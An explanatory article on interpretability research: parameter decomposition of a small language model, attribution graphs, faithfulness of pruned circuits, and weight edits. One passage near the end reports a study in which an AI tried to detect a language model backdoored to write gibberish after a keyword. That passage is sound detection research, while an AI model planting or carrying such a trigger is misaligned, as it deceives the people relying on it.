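Most rules depend on a single token, and few use more than two or three neighbouring ones. They can't easily express a condition such as "inside an open quotation", so a weight with that role would fail the test. A rule that passes describes when a weight matters but doesn't explain what it computes. The test also removes one weight at a time, so it would miss a weight whose function another weight can take over.

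The size of the unit affects its label. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds mostly to numbers, so "detects digits" seems a good description of the neuron as a whole. Each of its nine nonzero input weights has its own rule, including separate rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Bushnaq and colleagues report no comparable score for their 10,000 automated labels. The same test could work for subcomponents. One would remove a subcomponent everywhere, restore it only where its label applies, and measure how much of the damage disappears. The hard part would be turning an eight-word label into a rule that a program can apply to every token.

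### Broad, mixed and always-on roles

Some subcomponents have broader roles. One in the first MLP is important on female names and texts about women, but also in other contexts, particularly scientific ones. An output subcomponent in the third layer is important inside angle brackets and also in chat messages, most strongly at the line breaks. The frequency penalty should discourage such combinations, but it evidently doesn't remove them all. Another output subcomponent, in the second layer, seems to be important between an opening delimiter and a closing one, but Bushnaq and colleagues couldn't work out which delimiters.

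Other subcomponents have a single, very broad role. A value subcomponent in the last layer is important at more than a quarter of tokens, mostly delimiters and common words such as "the", "is" and "of". The last layer also has a key subcomponent that is important at almost every token and seems to support attention to recent tokens, much like the pair in the second layer.

Broad subcomponents make up a small share of the labels but a larger share of what the model uses at any one token, so the same few recur in explanations of different predictions. In the second layer, the average subcomponent in use is important at about 2.2% of tokens, while the previous-token key is important at 99.8%. The key therefore appears in explanations of single tokens about as often as 45 average subcomponents combined.

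The variety of the training text may explain some of the mixed roles. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a two-layer model trained only on simple stories, and found its components cleaner than those of the larger model. A model trained on a narrow range of text probably has fewer unrelated roles for one subcomponent to combine.

The labels also describe only one decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions of the vectors across runs with different random seeds and found that a typical subcomponent in one run had no close counterpart in another. They did not compare roles, so another run might contain a "there is" detector made of quite different vectors, or it might divide the same behaviour in another way. Labelling several runs and comparing the results would show which roles belong to the network and which come from the way one run split it.

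## Tracing the parts behind a single prediction

A label describes when a subcomponent matters across many texts. To explain one prediction, researchers also need to know which subcomponents work together on that prompt and how information passes between them. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this for a few short prompts in the 67-million-parameter model. Their main example is "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. About 205 subcomponents are important per token, so around 600 could be involved across the three tokens up to that point.

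Many of these subcomponents have little to do with predicting "her". The importance predictor was trained to preserve all the output probabilities at every position, so it also keeps subcomponents that only help to predict what follows "The" or "princess". Bushnaq and colleagues therefore narrowed the set to the subcomponents behind this one prediction, then measured the links between them to produce what they call an attribution graph.

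### Pruning for one token

The pruning keeps the target model and all the subcomponents fixed and changes only the importances:

1. Run the importance predictor on the prompt and list every subcomponent with an importance above 0 at each position. Only these are candidates for the graph.
2. Give each candidate its own adjustable importance, starting from the predictor's value.
3. Turn the importances into masks, once with random values of r and once with values chosen by an adversary. Run the ablated model with each and measure the cross-entropy for "her" after "lost".
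4. Adjust the importances to reduce the loss below, and repeat. The candidates that still have an importance above 0 at the end form the graph.

loss = 0.5 × CE_random + 0.5 × CE_adversarial + 0.09 × importance penalty

The two CE terms are the cross-entropies from step 3. Bushnaq and colleagues ran 2,000 steps for this prompt, although they say a few hundred are usually enough.

In VPD's training, the adversary has to reuse its masks on many texts, which keeps it from exploiting the random noise on any one of them. Here there is only one prompt, so Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary control only the candidates' masks and give all other subcomponents random masks. The graph therefore still depends on the predictor. If the predictor wrongly gives a needed subcomponent an importance of 0, the pruning can't bring it back, and only the random masks could reveal the mistake.

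The choice of loss also affects which parts the pruning keeps. Cross-entropy keeps falling until "her" has a probability of 1, so it favours sets of parts that give "her" a higher probability than the target model does. Bushnaq and colleagues mention KL divergence at the chosen position as an alternative, which would favour sets that match the target model's probabilities for all tokens, including its 0.586 for "her".

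Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, train a decomposition only for chosen inputs, which can be as few as a single prompt, without first decomposing the whole model. One large catch-all component handles all other data. They report that this recovers reproducible and mechanistically faithful circuits in language models trained on the Pile. The method should take much less compute than a full decomposition, but the parts it finds would describe the model only on the chosen inputs.

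### Measuring the links

The strength of the link from a source subcomponent s to a target subcomponent t is

attr(s → t) = (∂a_t / ∂a_s)* × a_s × g_s

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target (without the scaling by the length of U used earlier), and g_s is the source's importance. The derivative estimates how much the target's activation changes when the source's changes slightly. The asterisk means the calculation blocks every route through other subcomponents, so the link includes only the source's direct effect on the target.

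Suppose a source has an activation of 2. A middle subcomponent doubles this to 4, and the target's activation is 3 times the source's plus half the middle subcomponent's, which is 8. The ordinary derivative of the target with respect to the source is 4, because it includes the route through the middle subcomponent. This would give the source a contribution of 8 and the middle subcomponent another 2. The total of 10 exceeds the target's activation because it counts the route through the middle subcomponent twice. With that route blocked, the source contributes 6 and the middle subcomponent 2, which add up to 8.

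A direct link can skip layers, because the residual stream carries each contribution forward. Links between tokens occur only in attention, where a key or value subcomponent at one token can affect an output subcomponent at a later token. The last factor, g_s, removes links from subcomponents that are active but unimportant for this prediction.

### Two pathways to "her"

The graph for "her" has 150 subcomponents. Its two strongest positive links into "her" come from two separate pathways.

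The first carries the information that a princess is female:

1. The embedding of "princess" activates a subcomponent in the first MLP's up matrix, which activates one in the down matrix. The second of these is the subcomponent from the previous section that responds to texts about women, among other things.
2. This activates a value subcomponent in the last attention layer, still at "princess".
3. Attention moves the information to "lost", where an output subcomponent writes it to the residual stream and raises the probability of "her".

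The key subcomponent supports general attention to recent tokens in this layer, so the model doesn't seem to search for a gendered noun here. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the output subcomponent from the otherwise intact model, the top prediction changed to "his". This result is good evidence for the pathway because it doesn't depend on the pruning or on gradients.

The second pathway starts at "lost". Several subcomponents in the first MLP respond to verbs, and they activate an up subcomponent in the third MLP that is important mainly on verbs. Its importance on a word depends on context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is important on "do" and the first "like" but not on the second "like", which isn't a verb. The up subcomponent activates a down subcomponent that raises the probability of "her".

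Bushnaq and colleagues describe this pathway as predicting an object pronoun. "Possessive" might be more accurate, since "her" modifies "crown" here and the same pathway appears in their graph for "his", which is never an object pronoun.

### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also pruned the subcomponents for the prompt using the importances themselves as masks, instead of random or adversarial masks. Only six subcomponents remained, four in the first pathway and two in the second, and they match the strongest parts of the two pathways almost exactly. Pruning with random masks but no adversary left 14.

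The table shows the probability of the correct word when the researchers kept each graph's subcomponents and masked the others in three ways.

| Graph | Parts | Others removed | Others masked at random | Others masked by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", pruned with an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "her", pruned with random masks only | 14 | not given | not given | under 0.0005 |
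| "her", pruned by removal only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | under 0.0005 |
| "his", pruned with an adversary | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The adversarial result shows that the six parts in the graph don't fully account for the model's prediction of "her". Some combination of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents leaves "her" with almost no probability, because the six parts can't suppress the pathways that predict other words. The first two results alone could suggest that the rest of the model only interferes with the prediction.

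The six parts also seem to reach the answer differently from the target model, which relies on attention to the previous token to bring the information about gender to "lost". None of the six is a query or key subcomponent, so when the others are removed, "lost" should attend equally to "The", "princess" and itself. The information still reaches "lost" because the value subcomponent is present only at "princess".

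Graphs pruned without an adversary often do much better than the target model, which Bushnaq and colleagues see as further evidence that these graphs are unfaithful. This argument is weak, because the 150-part graph also reaches 1.000 when the other subcomponents are absent, and the loss rewards that result.

The difference in size between the two graphs isn't entirely due to the adversary, because the importance penalty had a weight of 1.0 for the six-part graph and only 0.09 for the 150-part one. With the lower weight, pruning by removal alone might have kept more than six parts.

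Even the larger graph is incomplete, since an adversary can lower the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443. That search took only four steps, the same number as during pruning, and a longer one might lower the probability further.

The graph could also include too many subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that all 150 probably play some role, because the pruning would otherwise have removed them. But some may be needed only to counter unusual mixtures of masks that an adversary finds and that never occur in the intact model.

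### A lady and a prince

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the small graph on a new prompt, "The lady lost her crown", using the same six subcomponents at the same positions. The model again predicted "her", with a probability of 0.895 when the other subcomponents were absent. When the others were randomly masked, the probability was 0.275, compared with 0.969 for the princess prompt. The six subcomponents therefore contain something more general than a memorized answer for "princess", but the prediction is much less stable under random masking on the new prompt.

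The target model gives "his" a probability of 0.512 in "The prince lost his crown". The graph pruned with an adversary has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same position in the princess graph. The shared subcomponents include the verb pathway but not the pathway for femaleness, as one would expect.

It is hard to tell how many of the remaining differences are due to gender. The importance penalty was lower for the prince (0.05 instead of 0.09), which probably helps explain why its graph is larger. One would also need to repeat the pruning on the same prompt to see how many subcomponents change by chance.

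Pruning the prince prompt by removal alone also leaves six subcomponents in two pathways. Two of the six are verb subcomponents from the first MLP that also appear in the 150-part princess graph. The other four carry information from "prince" to "lost" through the first MLP and the last attention layer. These four respond in both male and female contexts, but more often in male ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something in the text contradicts it. When they ran the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents from the prince graph, the model predicted "his". This is weak support, because the run left out the female pathway. The earlier result, that removing one subcomponent from the intact model changed "her" to "his", is stronger support.

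### Closing an angle bracket

To predict ">" after the prompt "< u , v", the model has to use the information that an angle bracket is open. It gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The graph pruned with an adversary has 158 subcomponents, most of which seem to specialize in closing brackets and other delimiters.

The two strongest links into ">" come from down subcomponents in the third and fourth MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues removed them from the target model:

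| Removed from the target model | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| The fourth-layer subcomponent | 0.158 |
| The third-layer subcomponent | 0.243 |
| Both | 0.046 |

Much of the lost probability went to other delimiters, such as ")". The model still seemed to represent that a delimiter was open, but no longer that it was an angle bracket.

Information about "<" reaches "v" partly through the second and third attention layers. The second layer, which generally attends to recent tokens and formatting boundaries, carries information forward from "<". This helps activate a query for opening delimiters in the third layer, which then carries forward more specific information about the bracket.

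Removing the graph's output subcomponents in the third attention layer at "v" lowered the probability of ">" to 0.02 in the target model and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. This fits the idea that the layer helps determine which kind of bracket the model closes.

The corresponding test in the second attention layer had very different results depending on how the researchers masked the other subcomponents:

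| Second-layer attention output parts removed from | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| The target model | 0.015 |
| The graph, with all other parts absent | about 1.000 |
| The graph, with an adversary masking the others | 0.021 |

The target model clearly depends on these parts, and the adversarial result supports this. If researchers had tested the graph only with all the other subcomponents absent, they would have concluded that the parts didn't matter. But removing these parts may also have damaged the model more generally. Its top prediction became the end-of-text marker, with a probability of only 0.056, so it no longer seemed to favor any token strongly.

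Pruning by removal alone reduced the bracket graph to 14 subcomponents. These predict ">" correctly when the others are absent but fail completely against an adversary. The main pathway Bushnaq and colleagues describe in this graph goes from "<" straight to the third attention layer, skipping the step in the second. The penalties were closer here than in the princess example (0.1 for the small graph and 0.05 for the large one), so the difference between 14 and 158 subcomponents is better evidence that the choice of masks matters.

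The large graph also led to a successful prediction. Most of its attention queries didn't seem to depend on the comma, so Bushnaq and colleagues wondered whether the model would already predict ">" after "u". It does, and ">" is its top choice there, with a probability of 0.119. It doesn't predict a closing bracket right after the comma.

### The charge against other circuit methods

From these cases, Bushnaq and colleagues infer that the same problem probably affects any method that selects parts of a network by masking without an adversary, which they say includes much of the published work on subnetworks. In their LessWrong announcement of the paper, they wrote more cautiously that the results cast "some doubt" on most other methods for finding subnetworks.

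Their evidence for such a broad claim is limited to a handful of prompts in one small model, and they fitted each graph to a single prediction. Many other methods fit one circuit to a whole task, so the circuit is less likely to get the right answers by luck. In a 2025 LessWrong post, for example, Leo Gao stresses that the circuits in weight-sparse models are "global rather than datapoint dependent".

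An independent test suggests that this isn't enough protection. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained small weight-sparse models on simple stories and applied a version of the pruning method by Gao and colleagues. The circuits were small and looked interpretable, and in most cases they were smaller than those of a dense model, as Gao and colleagues had found. But Drori found several signs that they misdescribe the model:

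- He changed a pronoun task so that the right answer was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10.
- In one pronoun circuit, attention was spread evenly over all tokens, whereas the same head in the original model attended strongly to the name.
- Some nodes changed roles. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.
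- In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right answer is "him". Drori pruned only on prompts where the two people had different genders. Many of the resulting circuits had learned to choose the opposite gender to the second name, so they failed when both names had the same gender. The original model got 81% of those cases right.

The second result closely resembles the six-part princess graph, where attention should also be even. Drori's circuits came from a whole task and a different kind of model, so the problem isn't limited to single prompts or to VPD's subcomponents.

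Drori also found that a pruned model can exaggerate a weak signal. Transformers rescale the residual stream before computing the output. Suppose the full stream has a length of 100, of which 10 points towards the right answer. Pruning may leave a stream of length 4, with 2 pointing that way. The useful share rises from 10% to 50%, so the signal is stronger after rescaling even though the circuit has lost most of it. When Drori kept the original scales during pruning, he needed much larger circuits for the same accuracy, and these didn't consistently generalize better.

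An important weakness of Drori's test is that he mostly set the removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replace them with their averages. He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits. He writes that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. He concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but does not conclude the same about weight-sparse training.

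### What the critics' opponents can reply

Someone who writes as one of the developers of the pruning method replied in the comments under Drori's post. They welcomed the work on better tests of faithfulness and called the evidence that nodes change roles "very crisp". They did not dispute the main conclusion, but they were surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits than averages, because they had generally found the opposite in their own experiments.

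Another commenter defended small circuits with an analogy. Someone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will find a usable screw, but we can still learn about an ordinary screw's purpose from its shape. Similarly, finding a circuit for a nonsense task doesn't prove that the circuit for a real task is an accident. Drori's results are compatible with this view, since the nonsense circuit had to be about three times as large. Researchers could use nonsense tasks as controls and give more weight to a real task's circuit when it is much smaller than the nonsense one.

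A more basic reply is that finding a small set of parts sufficient for a prediction is different from accounting for every part the model uses. The six princess parts show one route by which the model's weights can produce "her". They also match the strongest links in the larger graph, so they are a useful summary of where to look first. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that they are sufficient. The summary is wrong only if someone takes it to mean that the model doesn't use the other parts.

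This reply works for papers that claim only sufficiency, but not if the circuit is supposed to explain how the model reaches its answer or predict what it will do on new inputs. The bracket result is particularly relevant because removing the second-layer attention parts harmed the intact model without any adversary. Drori's name task shows that in practice a circuit can match the model on every kind of example used to find it and then give the opposite answer on another kind.

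Testing a circuit on difficult inputs is another way to find such failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which each of three published circuits differed most from the full model. This avoids the question of which combinations of ablations are realistic, because the model could receive these inputs. But it might not reveal a missing part if another part takes over its job on every input tested.

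### What an attribution graph leaves out

Attribution graphs are also common in work with cross-layer transcoders. Drori expects those graphs to be more faithful than his circuits because researchers don't prune them by directly optimizing the prediction, but he says someone should check this. His reason doesn't apply to VPD's graphs, which do come from such optimization and rely on the adversary to keep them faithful.

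Cross-layer transcoders have a different problem, which is that they can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step circuits. This matches the model's behaviour but hides how the model computes the answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found this in a toy model with a known mechanism. VPD's subcomponents stay within the original architecture, which should make this failure less likely, but the 14-part bracket graph shows that careless pruning can also lose a step.

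Each link is a single number that applies to only one prompt and can change when the activations do. For a more general picture, Bushnaq and colleagues also add up links across a dataset, adjusting for how often the source matters and how large the target's activation usually is. Because positive and negative effects can cancel out in this sum, they compute a second version using the absolute value of the target's activation.

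Gradients are especially misleading when attention is almost entirely on one token. Suppose a head gives two tokens scores of 10 and 0, and a single key subcomponent supplies the whole 10. The first token then gets 99.995% of the attention. Slightly changing its score has hardly any effect, so gradient times activation estimates the subcomponent's contribution to the attention weight at only about 0.00045. Removing the subcomponent would make the scores equal and lower the weight by about 0.5, roughly 1,100 times the estimate.

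Gradients can also miss or underestimate the effect of a subcomponent that keeps a neuron switched off, as in the earlier ReLU example. Many subcomponents in the 150-part graph may be there to suppress other predictions, and these could be necessary even if their links are weak.

A graph also isn't enough to compute the output without the original model, because it gives the strength of each link but not the function that turns a subcomponent's inputs into its activation. For up, query, key and value subcomponents, this function is close to a weighted sum of earlier activations, apart from the rescaling. For down and attention output subcomponents, it involves neurons or attention, so the effect of one input can depend on all the others.

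Bushnaq and colleagues made a first attempt to measure how complicated these interactions are. For each pair of up subcomponents in an MLP, they measured how strongly both connect to the same neurons and how often both are important and have large activations at the same token. They scaled the results so that a subcomponent's interaction with itself is 1. In the first MLP, most pairs scored far below 1. Many of the exceptions were pairs within the same component or pairs that included one of a few subcomponents that interact with nearly all the others.

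The second MLP had many more strong interactions, which they say may mean that layer's decomposition is somewhat faulty. They call the measure crude, and it doesn't show how much any interaction changes the output. They followed only a few of the strongest links by hand, though a graph with 150 subcomponents has 11,175 possible pairs.

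## Editing parts to test and use an account of their role

Most evidence for a part's role so far comes from removing it, and an ablation can only test the prediction that the model will lose some ability. Many different accounts of the part's role lead to that prediction. If removing a subcomponent stops a model from completing emoticons, the subcomponent might detect emoticons, but it might also detect informal writing in general or keep the activations at their usual size.

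An edit allows a more specific prediction. A subcomponent reads one direction and writes another, so a researcher who knows when it is active can give it a new write vector and predict what the model will do instead. If the account of its role is right, one behaviour should change as predicted and little else should.

### Making every emoticon look surprised

Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on the 67-million-parameter model. They wanted it to predict "o" after the first character of any emoticon, as in ":o", instead of ")" or "D". Colons also occur in lists, times and computer code, so the edit has to use something in the activations that distinguishes an emoticon's colon from other colons.

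1. They looked for subcomponents that are active on the first characters of emoticons but have little or no activation elsewhere, including on the same characters in other contexts. They list six in the down matrix of the third MLP (layer 2 in their numbering, which starts at 0), and picked one of them, number 2359.
2. They took the unembedding vector for "o", u_o. The model computes the logit of "o" from the dot product of this vector with the final residual stream, so adding a positive multiple of u_o to the stream raises the probability of "o".
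3. They replaced the subcomponent's write vector U with −αû, where û is u_o scaled to length 1 and α sets the strength of the edit.

The new weight matrix is

W′ = W − (U + αû)Vᵀ.

Subtracting UVᵀ removes the old subcomponent, and subtracting αûVᵀ adds the new one. The second minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's read vector V happens to have a negative dot product with the activations on emoticons. If the dot product is −2 and α is 3, the edited subcomponent adds −2 × (−3û) = 6û to the residual stream, which raises the logit of "o". With a write vector of +3û, it would add −6û and make "o" less likely.

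The researchers chose only the 768 numbers of the new write vector, and the read vector stayed the same.

Such an edit can do harm even where the subcomponent has low causal importance, because a contribution that can safely be removed may not be safe to replace with something else. If the dot product is −0.1 on some unrelated token, the edited subcomponent adds 0.3û there, even if the original contribution made no difference. A good target for editing therefore needs both low importance and low activation outside its role. The query subcomponent that helps detect "there is" would be a poor choice, because it is about equally active on "she is".

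Bushnaq and colleagues measured side effects in two ways, both using the KL divergence between the original and edited models:

- The nearby measure covers the 20 tokens before and the 20 tokens after each token where the subcomponent is important, in 50 held-out examples.
- The global measure covers tokens from the whole dataset where the subcomponent isn't important.

The nearby measure concentrates on text where the edit is most likely to interfere with something related. The global measure can detect damage anywhere, but because it averages over all kinds of text, a large change on a few rare tokens would hardly affect it.

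The edit raised the probability of "o" where the researchers expected it to, which is good evidence about when the subcomponent is active. It is much weaker evidence about what the subcomponent originally did there, because they discarded the original write vector. The edit would have worked even if that vector had favoured ")", "D" or nothing in particular.

They also measured success only on tokens where this subcomponent is active. The edit didn't change the write vectors of five other emoticon subcomponents in the same matrix, so some emoticons may begin at tokens where subcomponent 2359 is inactive. The results don't show how the edited model completes those emoticons.

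### The comparison with LoRA

The usual way to change a model's behaviour is to train it further. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a standard method, keeps a weight matrix fixed and trains a low-rank matrix to add to it. The manual edit also adds a low-rank matrix (of rank one), but a researcher chose it instead of training it.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRAs for the same down matrix, using 10 or 947 examples. Each example consisted of a token where subcomponent 2359 is important and the 20 tokens on either side. The loss rewarded the LoRA for predicting "o" after the central token and penalized changes to the predictions at the other tokens. They varied the weight of this penalty and the strength α of the manual edit, so they could compare the side effects of the LoRAs and the manual edit at similar probabilities of "o".

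| LoRA training | Fewer side effects nearby | Fewer side effects across the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | LoRA | Manual edit |
| 947 examples | LoRA | LoRA |

The LoRAs had an advantage on the nearby measure because their training penalized changes on the same kind of text. Training on only 10 examples provided little information about the rest of the dataset, and the manual edit did better there. With 947 examples, the LoRAs did better on both measures.

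The manual edit needs no training examples of its own, but it needs a decomposition, which takes a lot of compute. The LoRAs also benefited from the decomposition, because the subcomponent's causal importances were used to select their training examples. The comparison is therefore mostly useful to someone who already has a decomposition and is choosing between editing the write vector by hand and using the subcomponent to collect examples for a LoRA. With enough examples, the LoRA was more precise.

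Bushnaq and colleagues think manual edits are more promising when correctly labelled examples are hard to get, or when people want to understand the change they are making. They also note that this was the first interpretable edit they tried. The model's last layer comes after the edited matrix and also reads what the subcomponent writes, which may cause some of the side effects. A write vector that still raises "o" but mostly avoids the directions the last layer uses might work better.

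They admit that the example is "cherry picked". They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that deal only with them. The result shows that a manual edit can work when a subcomponent's role is this narrow, but it doesn't show how many of the model's other subcomponents could be edited as cleanly.

### Suppressing German with one number

In August 2026, a researcher at Goodfire tried a more restricted edit on the same model and decomposition. The researcher left every read and write vector unchanged and trained only the masks of a few subcomponents, starting from 1. Such fine-tuning can strengthen, weaken or reverse what the model already does, but it can't add a new mechanism.

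The task was to destroy the model's ability to predict German text while preserving its English. The target cross-entropy on German was about 10.83, the score for uniform guessing. Cross-entropy on English was supposed to rise by less than about 0.1. The baseline was a set of rank-one LoRAs, one for each of the 24 decomposed matrices, with about 55,000 trained numbers in total.

The first version trained 16 masks. With little German training text, it damaged English less than the LoRAs did, but the LoRAs overtook it as the amount of text increased. Both methods also often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian. The researcher had accidentally told the AI agent running the experiment to preserve only English instead of everything except German.

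To try to fix this, the researcher used the automated labels. Thirteen of the 16 were about foreign or non-English text in general, and only one mentioned German and no other language. That label belonged to a value subcomponent in the last attention layer, so the researcher trained only that subcomponent's mask.

| What was trained | Trained numbers | German tokens needed to reach the target | Damage to French and Spanish |
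|---|---|---|---|
| Mask of the German subcomponent | 1 | About 4 | Almost none |
| Rank-one LoRAs | About 55,000 | 32 | Often severe |
| Rank-four LoRAs | About 221,000 | 32 | Less, but still substantial |

The researcher also trained a single rank-one LoRA on just the matrix that contains the German subcomponent. It needed fewer German tokens than the LoRAs on all matrices, but more than the single mask, and it still did a lot of damage to French, Spanish and Italian. So making the edit selective depended on the directions within the matrix as well as the choice of matrix.

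In one respect, this is better evidence for a role than the emoticon edit, because the subcomponent kept its write vector. Changing how strongly it wrote in that direction affected predictions of German far more than those of English, French or Spanish, so its original output must matter for predicting German.

But the single-mask edit also damaged Italian. At the researcher's request, Claude examined the subcomponent and found that it was not purely German, and a brief look at the examples seemed to confirm this. Because the label was too narrow, anyone relying on it would have predicted the effect on Italian wrongly, which is a good reason to test a label on neighbouring cases before using it to plan an edit.

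The most precise solution gave the subcomponent a negative mask, so that it pushed the model away from German wherever it had helped before. Another solution made the subcomponent much larger, which also destroyed the model's German but did more damage elsewhere. Both solutions use mask values outside the range of 0 to 1 that VPD tests in training. The decomposition's robustness to ablations therefore doesn't guarantee that either edit is safe on other text, and one has to measure the side effects directly.

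The figure of four tokens also understates how much German text the method used. The decomposition had already processed a lot of it, and Gemini had used examples of it to write the label. The researcher concedes that the comparison is "cheating" in this sense. The experiment also didn't test directions from a sparse autoencoder, so it doesn't show whether parameter decomposition is better for this purpose than other ways of finding a German-related direction. The edit suppresses German without deleting what the model learned about it, because setting the mask back to 1 restores the original behaviour.

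### The same repair in different weights

A successful edit doesn't prove that the edited weights caused the original behaviour. In November 2026, for example, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a frontier language model from OpenAI, could edit another network's weights without gradient-based training. They call this weight-space programming.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeated itself until it reached its token limit. Astra could run the model on practice problems only a limited number of times. It traced the repetition to one direction that the MLPs of layers 15 and 19 write, and subtracted that direction from 64 columns of each MLP's output matrix. This changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%, and accuracy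 on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Astra's result does not show that it had found the weights behind the repetition, because edits elsewhere also raised accuracy. Kundu gave the same task to Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, which left layers 15 and 19 alone and changed only the output stage of the model it was editing. Claude rescaled the final activations and adjusted the logits of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Accuracy rose from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%, depending on how many times Claude could run the model. The rescaling alone, which makes the choice of tokens more random, raised accuracy to 21–22%.

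Stopping a loop is probably easy in many places, because any change that makes repeated text less likely could work. Astra may still have found the real cause, but the higher score isn't enough to show it. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) similarly notes that an editor may find a useful change by searching instead of by understanding the network. Astra could have searched, since Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) note in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that all the language-model experiments used Python and the Qwen experiment also involved running the model.

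Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could find a planted behaviour from the weights alone. They gave it two small language models, one of which they had trained to write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra picked out the altered model in all 10 runs when the poisoned text was spread throughout training, but it never found the keyword or described the behaviour.

An editor can also produce a behaviour with weights the model hardly used before. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had frontier models edit Qwen2.5-0.5B to do simple tasks such as naming antonyms or capitals. The sparsest edits put the task into a few MLP units that had been almost inactive and made them respond to the format of the prompt. One editor, Claude Fable 5.1, reached an average accuracy of 88.5% in the runs it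 finished, but accuracy fell to 13% when the same items appeared in a question-and-answer format. Because these edits install a new mechanism, they provide little evidence about how the unedited model would do the task.

Changing few weights doesn't guarantee few side effects either. Gemini 4 Argon's edits lowered accuracy on other tasks by an average of 13 points. Skianis and Likas found such interference even from edits that changed only 4,478 parameters.

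### Labels that still need testing

The emoticon and German experiments tested the roles of very few of the roughly 10,000 automatically labeled subcomponents. The emoticon subcomponent is in the third layer and the German one is in the fourth, so the model does relatively little computation after them. Edits in the first two layers would probably be harder to predict, because they could affect many more later parts.

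Neither experiment edited a query or key subcomponent, but such an edit could test the account of "it is" and "there is". If a researcher changed the read vector of the "there" key so that the key also responded to "she", attention from "is" to "she" should rise. If it didn't, the account would be incomplete.

To estimate how reliable the labels are in general, researchers would have to choose subcomponents at random and predict each edit's effect in writing before making it. They would also need controls, such as equally large edits to other subcomponents in the same matrix, to show that the chosen subcomponent matters. Edits that combine many subcomponents need their own tests, because the decomposition isn't robust to every combination of ablations.
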